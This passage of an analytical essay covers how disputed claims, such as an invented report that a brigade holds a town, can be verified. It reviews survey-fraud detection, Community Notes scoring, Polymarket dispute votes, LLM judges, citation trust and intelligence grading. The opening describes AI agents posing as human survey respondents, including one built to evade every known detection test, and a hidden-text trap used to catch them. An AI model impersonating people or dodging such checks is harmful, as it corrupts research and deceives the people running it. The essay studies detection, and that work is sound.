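The best measurement so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave twelve detection tests to AI agents and to 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Five tests worked well, including one that checked for typing too fast or too regular for a human and one that hid an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed at least one of the five, while every commercial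 agent working from simple instructions did.

Zhang and colleagues used these tests on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent at a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate is not clearly different from the rate for real people. Westwood's critics therefore seem right about some platforms and wrong about others. Some of the respondents who failed may be real people who broke the rules, for instance by looking up answers.

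A pollster can disclose which platform it used, which is very useful given these differences, but it can't disclose fake respondents it hasn't noticed. Publishing the detection tests in advance could even make fake respondents harder to catch. An agent built by someone who already knew all the tests was never caught, although it cost $6.23 per survey to run and a participant earned only $1. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly, so a pollster could publish the old ones with the results and use new ones next time.

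People who use a chatbot to help with their answers are harder to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. They may not all have been using a chatbot, but the low failure rate at Prolific doesn't rule out chatbot use, because the tests look for agents working alone.

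Some researchers use language models as respondents on purpose, since they are far cheaper than people. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from their earlier answers, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less. *Simulating Public Opinion*, also from 2025, argues that facts such as age and sex are often not enough to predict what someone thinks, and adds attitudes and moral values to each simulated person's description. That may work better, but someone still has to survey real people to learn their attitudes.

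Newer models may imitate people more closely, but the only way to check is to ask people. On a subject no pollster has covered, such as the brigade's rule in T, nobody would know whether the simulated answers were right. AAPOR's new code requires researchers to identify AI-generated answers and not to call them a poll, so readers can at least see that the "800 respondents" behind a percentage were 800 outputs from a model.

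### Rerunning the poll of T

If the pollster has published the individual answers, an auditor can check that the agent copied the percentage correctly and also recalculate it using several defensible methods. Morris recommends that pollsters publish the results of several such methods themselves. For the sentence "Most people from T support Brigade B", the auditor would find 60 per cent support among those who stayed, but 40 per cent when those who fled are counted in full. The sentence is true only if "people from T" excludes more than two-thirds of those who fled, and more interviews cannot settle whether it should.

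The auditor can also calculate how much non-response would have to skew the poll to change its conclusion. For true support to be 50 per cent instead of 40, the brigade's opponents would have to be about 1.6 times as likely as its supporters to answer the phone, both among those who stayed and those who fled. The data can't show whether they were, but people who dislike an armed brigade probably have more reason than its supporters to avoid a stranger's questions about it, so the true figure is more likely to be below 40 per cent than above 50.

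## Can an open procedure decide a disputed fact?

If people still disagree after an auditor has rerun every calculation, they can choose a procedure and accept its result. Professional fact-checkers, the Community Notes system on the social network X and the betting site Polymarket all give verdicts on disputed claims and publish much of how they reach them. An agent writing about T could cite any of them. But "rated false", "rated helpful" and "resolved to yes" mean different things, and a reader who follows the citation needs to know what the verdict was about.

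### What fact-checkers agree on

A fact-checker chooses a public claim, collects evidence about it, and publishes an article that lists the sources and usually gives a rating such as "mostly false". The International Fact-Checking Network certifies fact-checking organisations. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) explains that the network's assessors check whether an organisation is fair, corrects its mistakes, and is open about its sources, funding and methods. Certification therefore describes how the organisation works, much as membership of AAPOR's Transparency Initiative does for a pollster, but it doesn't show that any particular rating is right.

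In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) object that fact-checkers often treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. Suppose the ministry's spokesman says, "We have freed T and the enemy will never return." He is claiming that the brigade holds the town, that its people are better off, and that every future attack will fail. If a fact-checker rates the statement "half true", readers can't tell which of these claims are true. Uscinski and Butler think such practices come from assuming that facts are unambiguous and so can't be the subject of genuine political debate.

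Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler's sample included outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, so they had a selection problem of their own. She also inferred from fact-checkers' agreement with each other that they are accurate. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily.

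Fact-checkers agree with each other fairly well where anyone has measured it. Chloe Lim compared 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact with 325 by the Washington Post's Fact Checker. According to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two organisations gave 49 of them the same rating and 22 a close one, or 92 per cent in total. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two people choosing at random on a five-step scale would pick the same or neighbouring steps 52 per cent of the time. Agreement was also much lower for statements in the middle of the scale. In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues compared 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, and found only one real conflict after allowing for minor differences in the ratings.

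These figures can't show whether two organisations agree because they are right or because they share a bias, but the type of claim can help. If they agree that somebody doctored a photo of a shark on a flooded motorway, political bias is an unlikely reason, because the photo doesn't matter to either political party. Bias is a more plausible reason if they agree that a tax cut didn't cause a recovery. Uscinski makes a similar distinction between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes. The claim about T concerns a plain matter of fact, but the fact-checker would have to rely on the same ministries and videos as everyone else.

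Readers also can't tell from high agreement how the fact-checkers chose their claims. Suppose two defence ministries each make 100 claims, 20 of them false. A fact-checker who examines 15 of one ministry's false claims and 5 of the other's can publish 20 correct verdicts, with full sources, and still leave readers thinking that one ministry lies three times as often. To notice this, a reader would need to know which claims the fact-checker had skipped.

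### How Community Notes scores a note

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its partnership with American fact-checkers, whom he called "too politically biased", and adopt a system modelled on X's Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can examine how it selects notes.

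Twitter staff designed the system before the company became X, under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful":

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is a constant that reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
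- $i_n$ is the note's quality, in the sense of how helpful raters find it once the model has accounted for everything else.
- $f_u f_n$ is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's. The product is positive when rater and note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers people's viewpoints from the ratings alone. It chooses values for viewpoint and quality that predict those ratings closely, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the software attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint as far as it can and only the remainder to quality. In the 2022 version, X shows a note if its quality value, $i_n$, is at least 0.40.

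Suppose a post claims that Brigade B controls T, and a volunteer adds a true note saying that residents filmed enemy soldiers patrolling there this afternoon. The brigade's opponents, whose viewpoint is +1, all rate the note helpful (1), and its supporters, whose viewpoint is −1, all rate it unhelpful (0). Let the constant be 0.5 and everyone's leniency be 0. Matching these ratings requires $i_n + f_n = 0.5$ for opponents and $i_n - f_n = -0.5$ for supporters. The solution is $i_n = 0$ and $f_n = 0.5$, so the model attributes the whole reaction to viewpoint and the true note stays hidden.

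More votes from the same camp barely change this. The table gives the scores for different sets of ten raters, with the penalties included.

| Raters | Rated it helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine opponents in favour, one supporter against | 90% | 0.50 | 0.00 | Hidden |
| Ten opponents in favour | 100% | 0.42 | 0.08 | Hidden |
| Five opponents and five supporters in favour | 100% | 0.00 | 0.49 | Shown |

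Until the end of February 2022, Birdwatch used a simpler rule that accepted any note that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful, and all three of these notes would have passed. The newer formula is much better at stopping one camp from publishing whatever it likes, but it has no term for whether a note is true. If both supporters and opponents wrongly believed that the flag video was two years old, a note saying so would also score 0.49.

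Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, state that there is no ground truth for note quality. They propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings, once the effect of viewpoint is removed, are more consistent with the quality estimates the software has learned from all the ratings. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 American election, their method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the standard one to bring a note's score near the value it would have with very many ratings. If that value is wrong, the method reaches the wrong answer sooner. They could compare scores with the truth only in artificial data, where they had set the truth themselves.

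The original system selects raters in the same circular way. It runs the formula once to give each note a provisional label, then drops raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time. This removes careless raters and vandals, but could also remove someone who was right before everyone else.

### What a displayed note is worth

Stewart and colleagues cite research by Allen and colleagues (2024) suggesting that displayed notes tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. This makes sense because a note usually needs a convincing source to persuade people who would prefer it to be wrong.

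Other favourable results are weaker evidence of truth. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a selected note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the post. The experiment measured persuasion, so a persuasive false note on a true post would also have counted as a success. Several studies have found that balanced crowds judge news about as well as fact-checkers, but these studies usually treat the fact-checkers' ratings as correct. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad complain in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* that the whole field lacks a reliable way to determine what is true.

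Many accurate notes never appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined notes that accurately debunked election misinformation and found that 74 per cent had not won enough agreement to be shown. This was one group's sample on an especially divisive subject, so the rate for all notes may be quite different.

Suppose 26 per cent of misleading posts get a displayed note and 2 per cent of accurate posts wrongly get one. A reader who starts at even odds should think there is a 93 per cent chance that a post with a note is misleading, and a 43 per cent chance that a post without one is. An agent that takes the absence of a note to mean that a post is true would therefore often be wrong.

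The topic matters a lot. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the formula to 212.9 million public ratings and used keywords to sort some of the notes by topic.

| Topic | Share of notes that X published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
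| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |
| All notes | 10.85% |

A low pass rate could mean that raters are divided or that the notes are bad, and the table can't show which. Even so, notes about one war pass twice as often as notes about another. An agent that relied on Community Notes would get far more help identifying a fake giveaway than checking claims about a bombing in Gaza.

Andreou and Sirivianos also argue that raters disagree along two lines, whereas X's model has only one. The first is roughly left against right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news, and notes on Ukraine and COVID are the most extreme on it. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on the second line, but 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. Adding the second line to the formula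 would not be enough to get these notes published, because they score low on quality either way. The ratings can't determine which disagreements a note must bridge, so someone would have to decide.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found that fewer notes reached a verdict after the current formula replaced majority voting. The notes may have improved, but the evidence is weak. Ten outside evaluators judged 160 notes from before and after the change and gave the later ones an average score of 28.8, compared with 15.5 for the earlier ones. With so few notes, a gap that size could easily be chance. The paper also cites a finding that displayed notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, when most of the reposting is over, which is usually too late for a claim about who took a town that morning.

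Outsiders can also try to sway the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the story asked its roughly 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. X's public data can show that the ratings changed, but not that a Telegram message caused the change.

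### How Polymarket settles a bet

On Polymarket, people bet on yes-or-no questions about events by buying shares that pay one dollar if the answer turns out to be "yes" and nothing if it is "no". The bets run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, explains why this creates what engineers call the oracle problem. A program on the ledger can't look up the news, because every computer has to get the same result when it repeats a calculation, and a web page might return different things to different computers. Somebody therefore has to write the answer into the ledger, which preserves it whether or not it is true.

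Polymarket gets its answers through a service called UMA:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. Others have a set period, from two hours to two days, to dispute it. If nobody does, the answer becomes final.
3. On Polymarket, a first dispute usually resets the question, and someone proposes an answer again.
4. If someone disputes that too, the holders of UMA's own digital token vote, with more tokens giving more votes. They vote in secret and then reveal their choices, which takes two to four days. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

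Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed this history from the ledger and found 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, so about 1 per cent of proposals led to a dispute. Most of the others probably answered easy questions, such as who won a match, but they were not necessarily all correct. A false answer that nobody noticed or bothered to challenge would look the same in the ledger as a correct one. Nechepurenko calls an answer final when nobody can change it through the ordinary challenge route, and adds that this is "not a claim about metaphysical truth".

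The question can also change. A market's title only summarizes it, and the detailed rules specify the deadline, the sources that count and what to do in odd cases. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, most added after the system had requested an answer but before anyone proposed one. Many were probably sensible, since nobody can foresee every case, but they may have changed what "yes" meant after some people had already bet.

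### The suit

In May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. At a NATO summit in late June, he appeared in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account posted, "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night."

The first answer, on 1 July, was "yes". Traders disputed it, and after about nine days of argument the token holders settled on "no". By then people had traded about $242 million on the question, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Both answers brought accusations of manipulation.

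Nobody disputed the photographs, and the proposals, disputes and final vote were all public, but people still couldn't agree on what counted as a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition, although most people wouldn't think of it as one. More openness could not have resolved the disagreement, but defining "suit" in the rules might have.

The traders who lost also had an argument based on the market's own standard. One said that articles in reputable outlets had been more than enough to establish a "credible reporting consensus" that the outfit was a suit. But UMA had settled a similar market in May by deciding that a similar outfit was not a suit.

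Precedent matters because UMA has no independent answer to check votes against, so it can only penalise voters for disagreeing with the majority. A voter might think Zelensky wore a suit but expect a 70 per cent chance that "no" will win. If being on the winning side earns one token and being on the losing side costs one, voting "no" gains 0.4 tokens on average and voting "yes" loses 0.4, so the voter does better by voting against their own opinion.

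Defenders of this design argue that the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to coordinate on. If everyone can see that a team won 2–1, each voter expects the others to say so and therefore has a reason to vote honestly. This works less well when the truth is unclear, which is also when disputes are most likely.

Large holders could make things worse, because the ten biggest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 30 per cent of those used in an average vote. All of UMA's tokens were worth about $95 million, much less than the $242 million traded on the suit. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the temptation to manipulate the vote, because trading volume counts the same money again each time a share changes hands. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied it.

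The procedure can also fail when the wording is fairly clear. In March 2025 Polymarket settled a market about a minerals deal too early and incorrectly, as The Defiant reports. The company promised better monitoring.

A market on T would have an extra weakness if its rules named a particular map as the deciding source. Someone who bet on a capture could profit by changing the map, even if no soldier had moved. The unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map lasted only one night, but that is long enough if a market's deadline falls during it. Voters who said that the map showed a capture would have applied the rules correctly.

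### Language models as judges

Language models have no tokens at stake, so some researchers have tested them as a replacement for the vote. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions. They told the models to use only information available before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the same answer as UMA in 90 per cent of cases, and the weakest model did so in 71 per cent.

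Wen and colleagues treat UMA's decisions as ground truth, although unhappiness with those decisions is a main reason for considering a replacement. If token holders got 13 of the 259 decisions wrong, a model that was always right would score about 95 per cent, while one that repeated every mistake would score 100. The test shows that models can predict the vote quite well, which is useful for betting on it, but it doesn't show how often the models are right.

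The models were much worse at predicting which markets would be disputed. They were given only the rules and dates of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, and were right 40 to 57 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mainly from messy events rather than unclear rules. But the suit suggests that unclear rules can cause disputes too, and the models may have been bad at spotting ambiguity.

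Kota used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange whose staff decide outcomes from sources they specify beforehand. Three models read the same search results. The best single model agreed with Kalshi on 82.4 per cent of the questions, and a vote of all three, weighted by confidence, agreed on 83.4 per cent. When the models debated and could revise their answers, agreement was only about 76 per cent, because models with right answers switched to wrong ones that other models gave confidently.

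The vote added only one percentage point because the models tended to make the same mistakes. They had also read the same evidence, like the five agents that read one misleading feed about Charlie Hebdo. These models are small or older, and today's best models would probably do better, but their mistakes won't necessarily be more independent.

Disagreement among the models still helped identify the questions they were more likely to get wrong. All three gave the same answer with high confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and those answers matched Kalshi 97.9 per cent of the time. On the rest, the vote was right only about 71 per cent of the time, and Kota recommends sending those to people. Accuracy also varied by subject, from above 92 per cent for sports and finance, where official results exist, to below 67 per cent for questions about cryptocurrency and companies. A question about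 T has no official result that both sides accept, so even a unanimous answer would deserve less trust than Kota's overall figure suggests.

### Who controls the judges

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes institutions that would judge whether AI systems tell the truth, both before and after companies release them. It suggests that these systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

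This standard is clever because a judge can sometimes apply it without knowing the answer. On the invented figures used earlier, after a ministry's announcement there is still a 40 per cent chance that its soldiers only raided the town. An agent that had access to those figures and still wrote "Brigade B controls the town of T" without qualification was arguably negligent, even if the brigade did control the town. But someone must first have established what happened in enough earlier towns to produce the figures. An institution of this kind would therefore be best at catching careless statements on subjects where people usually find out the truth later.

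Evans and colleagues also worried that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes governments that have set up their own evaluators instead. The Russian state backs a project called War on Fakes, which uses the language of fact-checking to endorse official claims and dismiss others as manipulation. It also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network. Crowdsourcing does not protect against this either. During the pandemic, a Russian state-sponsored site called Coronafake asked the public to collect news reports that contradicted official figures.

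A state-aligned fact-check can be right about the detail it examines and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Asmolov reports that fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime pointed out that some images of protests had been altered with AI, and presented this as evidence that the protests themselves were staged.

An agent that looks for a fact-check of the claim about T may therefore find one from each side, both with sources and a clear verdict. Openness helps a little, because if an organisation publishes all its verdicts, readers can count how often it has ruled against its funder. If it never has, across hundreds of disputed claims about a war, it is probably repeating the funder's position.

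Asmolov expects national AI systems to deepen the divide. Russia has begun drafting a law to ban Western models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Journalists have found that Russian models heavily censor questions about the war in Ukraine, while the Chinese model DeepSeek avoids sensitive Chinese subjects. If each country's fact-checkers rely on that country's models, two AI systems could check the same sentence about T and reach opposite conclusions, each with a complete record of how it reached them.

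Asmolov proposes that AI systems stop judging what is true and instead show how different sides interpret an event and what each account assumes. This could work well for questions such as whether the fall of a town was a liberation, where people can agree on what happened and disagree about what it meant. A government would also gain less by controlling such a system, because it issues no verdict. The proposal works poorly for the question of who held T that afternoon, because at least one ministry's account is false and presenting both as perspectives would lend credibility to a false account. Asmolov says that accepting several interpretations doesn't make them all equally valid or make evidence irrelevant. But someone still has to weigh the evidence, and a government can choose who does.

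## What should a system report when a claim cannot be verified?

An agent that finds two opposing fact-checks of the claim about T could still write "Brigade B controls the town of T", with three citations and a link to its log. Experiments suggest that many readers would trust the sentence more because of the citations and link, without opening any of them.

### How readers respond to citations

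In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations were web pages that a search engine had matched to the answer after the chatbot wrote it, and for others they were random pages from other people's questions.

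Answers without citations had an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for one citation and 8.17 for five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised the rating by about 0.39 points. Answers with random citations were rated about 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, and only 0.13 points higher than those with none. That 0.13-point difference could also be chance, and Ding and colleagues report no direct test of it, though they conclude that even random citations raised trust.

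Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent, and gave those answers lower ratings. Checking may not have reduced their trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. Those who checked a random citation didn't rate the chatbot's next answers noticeably lower.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among people asking their own questions. Users of their website sent a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. In over 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model then judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.27)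 as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with winning.

These are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations. And people may prefer an answer without believing it. But an operator who wants to attract users probably has more reason to add citations than to check that they support the text.

### Openness for people who cannot check

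The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a more general argument in the 2002 Reith Lectures. According to the summary of her fourth lecture in the BBC's *A Question Of Trust* (2002), transparency may not improve trust and may even give people more ways to deceive the public. O'Neill argued that disclosure helps only people who can understand the information, find out who produced it and test it in some way. Publishing more information does little for everyone else, and may leave them less sure whom to believe.

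She also thought that openness can make people less frank. A teacher who knows that a pupil will read the reference may write something bland. She concluded that institutions should try to reduce deception rather than secrecy, since a secret need not deceive anyone.

Most readers of the sentence about T couldn't use a hash chain and a thousand log entries to check it. The usual reply is that experts can check for them. Most drivers can't test their car's brakes, but they benefit when an engineer does. A few specialists found the coding error in the study of ideological bias among researchers, and people who had never seen the data could then discount the study's conclusion.

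This reply works well when experts have a reason to look and readers can tell which experts to believe. It works less well for a single sentence about one town, which may never attract an expert, or may attract one from each side. The expert also has to report the result to someone who can't repeat the check, so someone still has to decide what to write.

### Grading the source and the information

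Intelligence services have long written for readers who can't inspect the evidence. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's naval intelligence division developed a code that NATO still uses. It consists of a letter grade for the source, based mainly on its past record, and a number grade for the information, based on how well it fits with everything else that is known.

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course how likely a report with each grade was to be true. The table gives their average answers.

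| Source | Chance that the report is true | Information | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | not asked | 6: truth cannot be judged | not asked |

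Grading the source separately from the claim is useful because a reliable source can pass on an unlikely story and a known liar can tell the truth. An analyst who has no basis for a grade can give the source an F or the claim a 6, much as Zhao's auditor can answer "undecidable".

An analyst might grade the ministry's statement about T as C3. But if the analyst counted the video and the news article as "other sources", the grade would be C1, and by the captains' figures the chance that the statement is true would rise from 60 to 87 per cent. Samet raised this problem, asking what happens when a few sources confirm each other by repeating the same highly improbable item. The code works only if somebody has already traced where the sources got their information.

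Analysts also find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Samet describes an army field exercise that Baker and colleagues reported in 1968. In that exercise, 87 per cent of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. About three-quarters were B2. A commander who sees B2 on most reports can't use it to choose between them. In a later study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the official answer on 15 per cent of source grades and 49 per cent of information grades, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

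Samet's captains agreed closely on the order of the grades but not on what they meant. "Possibly true" meant a 40 per cent chance to one captain and 80 per cent to another. Interpretations of "not usually reliable" ranged from 15 to 70 per cent. About three-quarters of the captains also assumed that a report's letter grade was a good guide to its number grade, although the army manual's instructions were to judge the two independently.

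The wording of a question can even reverse how people rank two grades. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed 74 intelligence analysts combinations of grades without a report attached. The analysts rated E1 above A5 when asked how likely the information was to be accurate, but A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy it was. A system that displays only a "trust score" may therefore lead readers to think about the source when they need to think about the claim.

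### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies follow a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The directive, known as ICD 203, separates how likely something is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives each term for likelihood a range:

| Term | Probability |
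|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts need fixed probability ranges for their terms because they mean different things by the same words. In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, later asked the others who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

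Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on how much new evidence could change the figure. An ordinary coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and watching a few tosses would hardly change that figure. If a coin is bent and nobody knows which side the bend favours, the likelihood of heads is also 50 per cent, but ten tosses could move it to 30 or 70. Only the ordinary coin's figure deserves high confidence. The 60 per cent for T is more like the bent coin's figure, because one video from the next street could change it a lot.

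ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may confuse the two. But confidence and likelihood aren't fully independent. An analyst who calls an attack almost certain can't sensibly have low confidence in that estimate, because low confidence would mean that new evidence could easily change it.

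Several other rules in the directive would suit an AI agent. Analysts have to distinguish information from their own assumptions and consider other explanations. They should also name the evidence that would change their judgement and say when a judgement differs from an earlier one. Without that last rule, an agent that wrote about T every day could drop a claim without telling the readers who had believed it.

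### Scoring the probabilities later

Stating a probability also gives readers a way to test the agent once the truth comes out. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $p_i$ is the probability the agent gave to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. The score ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst).

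Take an agent that makes ten claims, seven of which prove true. If it gives each a probability of 70 per cent, it gets

$$\frac{7\times(0.7-1)^2+3\times(0.7-0)^2}{10}=\frac{0.63+1.47}{10}=0.21$$

If a system states all ten claims as certain, the seven true ones score 0 and the three false ones score 1 each, for an average of 0.30 (lower is better). Giving every claim 50 per cent scores 0.25, which is better than certainty but worse than giving every claim 70 per cent. A system that could tell the claims apart, and gave 90 per cent to the true ones and 20 per cent to the false ones, would score 0.019.

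The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the agent believes that a claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true and reports $p$, its expected score is

$$0.7(1-p)^2+0.3p^2$$

which is lowest when $p$ is 0.7. The agent does worse, by its own estimate, if it reports anything else. A voter on UMA, by contrast, can gain by voting against their own opinion.

Agents' scores can be compared only if the agents assessed the same claims. An agent that assigns a 95 per cent probability to claims that are true 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.05, but it may have chosen easier claims than the agent that scored 0.21. Readers also need many claims to judge whether an agent's probabilities are accurate. If an agent assigns a 60 per cent probability to the capture of each of 20 towns, and the captures are independent, anywhere from 8 to 16 of them could turn out to be real without casting much doubt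 on its figures.

### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

AI systems have recently built good records of this kind. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that AI models were still behind its professional forecasters, but projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027.

AI systems may have caught up sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggested that they had reached parity with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its changing set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also took second and fifth place. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, which is impressive, but journalists are less likely to write about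 developers who lost money.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, qualifies these results. Parity means that the institute's test found no statistically significant difference between the AI systems and skilled people. The tournaments are also closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. AI forecasters sometimes fail to read a web page, misapply probability or trust their reasoning too much, as people also do. The AI systems' great advantage is the amount they can read. For one question, an AI worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

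AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may not do well on other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the systems FRI tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Newer systems have probably improved, but FRI is still working on a better test.

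An agent's good forecasting record is only a weak reason to take its 60 per cent estimate for T seriously, because forecasting tournaments use questions that somebody can answer by a deadline. Most questions about a hidden battle can't be answered that way.

### Claims that nobody can score

Some contested claims are eventually resolved, though others may never be. For example, Zelensky's visit to Kupyansk let people score any probability an agent had given to Russia's claim of encirclement.

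The evidence may no longer exist, as may be true of the remains of the weapon that hit the Al-Ahli hospital. Or it may stay secret, as military orders usually do.

Some claims cannot be verified because nobody has made the necessary measurement. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system from the company FutureSearch gave a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It also warned that the result might be impossible to measure, because the country doesn't routinely count colds across the population. Claims about what the people of T think of the brigade have the same problem if no pollster can work there.

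Claims about causes are even harder to verify. Testing an agent's claim that T fell because the enemy had moved its artillery would require fighting the battle again with the artillery left where it was. FRI uses the strategy game Freeciv as a partial substitute. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, then compare an AI's causal forecasts with what happens. However, an agent that predicts the game well could still be bad at predicting a war.

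A claim can also fail to resolve because its wording is too vague. An agent can avoid this by predicting something more definite, such as whether the Institute for the Study of War will map T as captured by the end of the month. That prediction is easy to score, but the score would measure how well the agent predicts the map. If the flag misled both the institute's analysts and the agent, the agent would get an excellent score for a false belief.

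When a claim will probably never be resolved, an agent can still report its score on the most similar claims that were. It should say that these are different claims and were probably easier.

### A model report on T

With these methods, the agent could replace "Brigade B controls the town of T" with the following.

> The defence ministry says that Brigade B has taken control of the town of T. This is probably true, but every source found so far depends on the brigade. "Control" here means that the brigade can move freely through most of the town and the enemy cannot.
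>
> - *Records:* The agent ran four searches and opened three pages, which an outside ledger confirms. It did not search for a denial by the other side.
> - *Authenticity:* The statement is on the ministry's own website. Landmarks and shadows indicate that the video shows T's town hall soon after dawn. Nobody has examined the original file.
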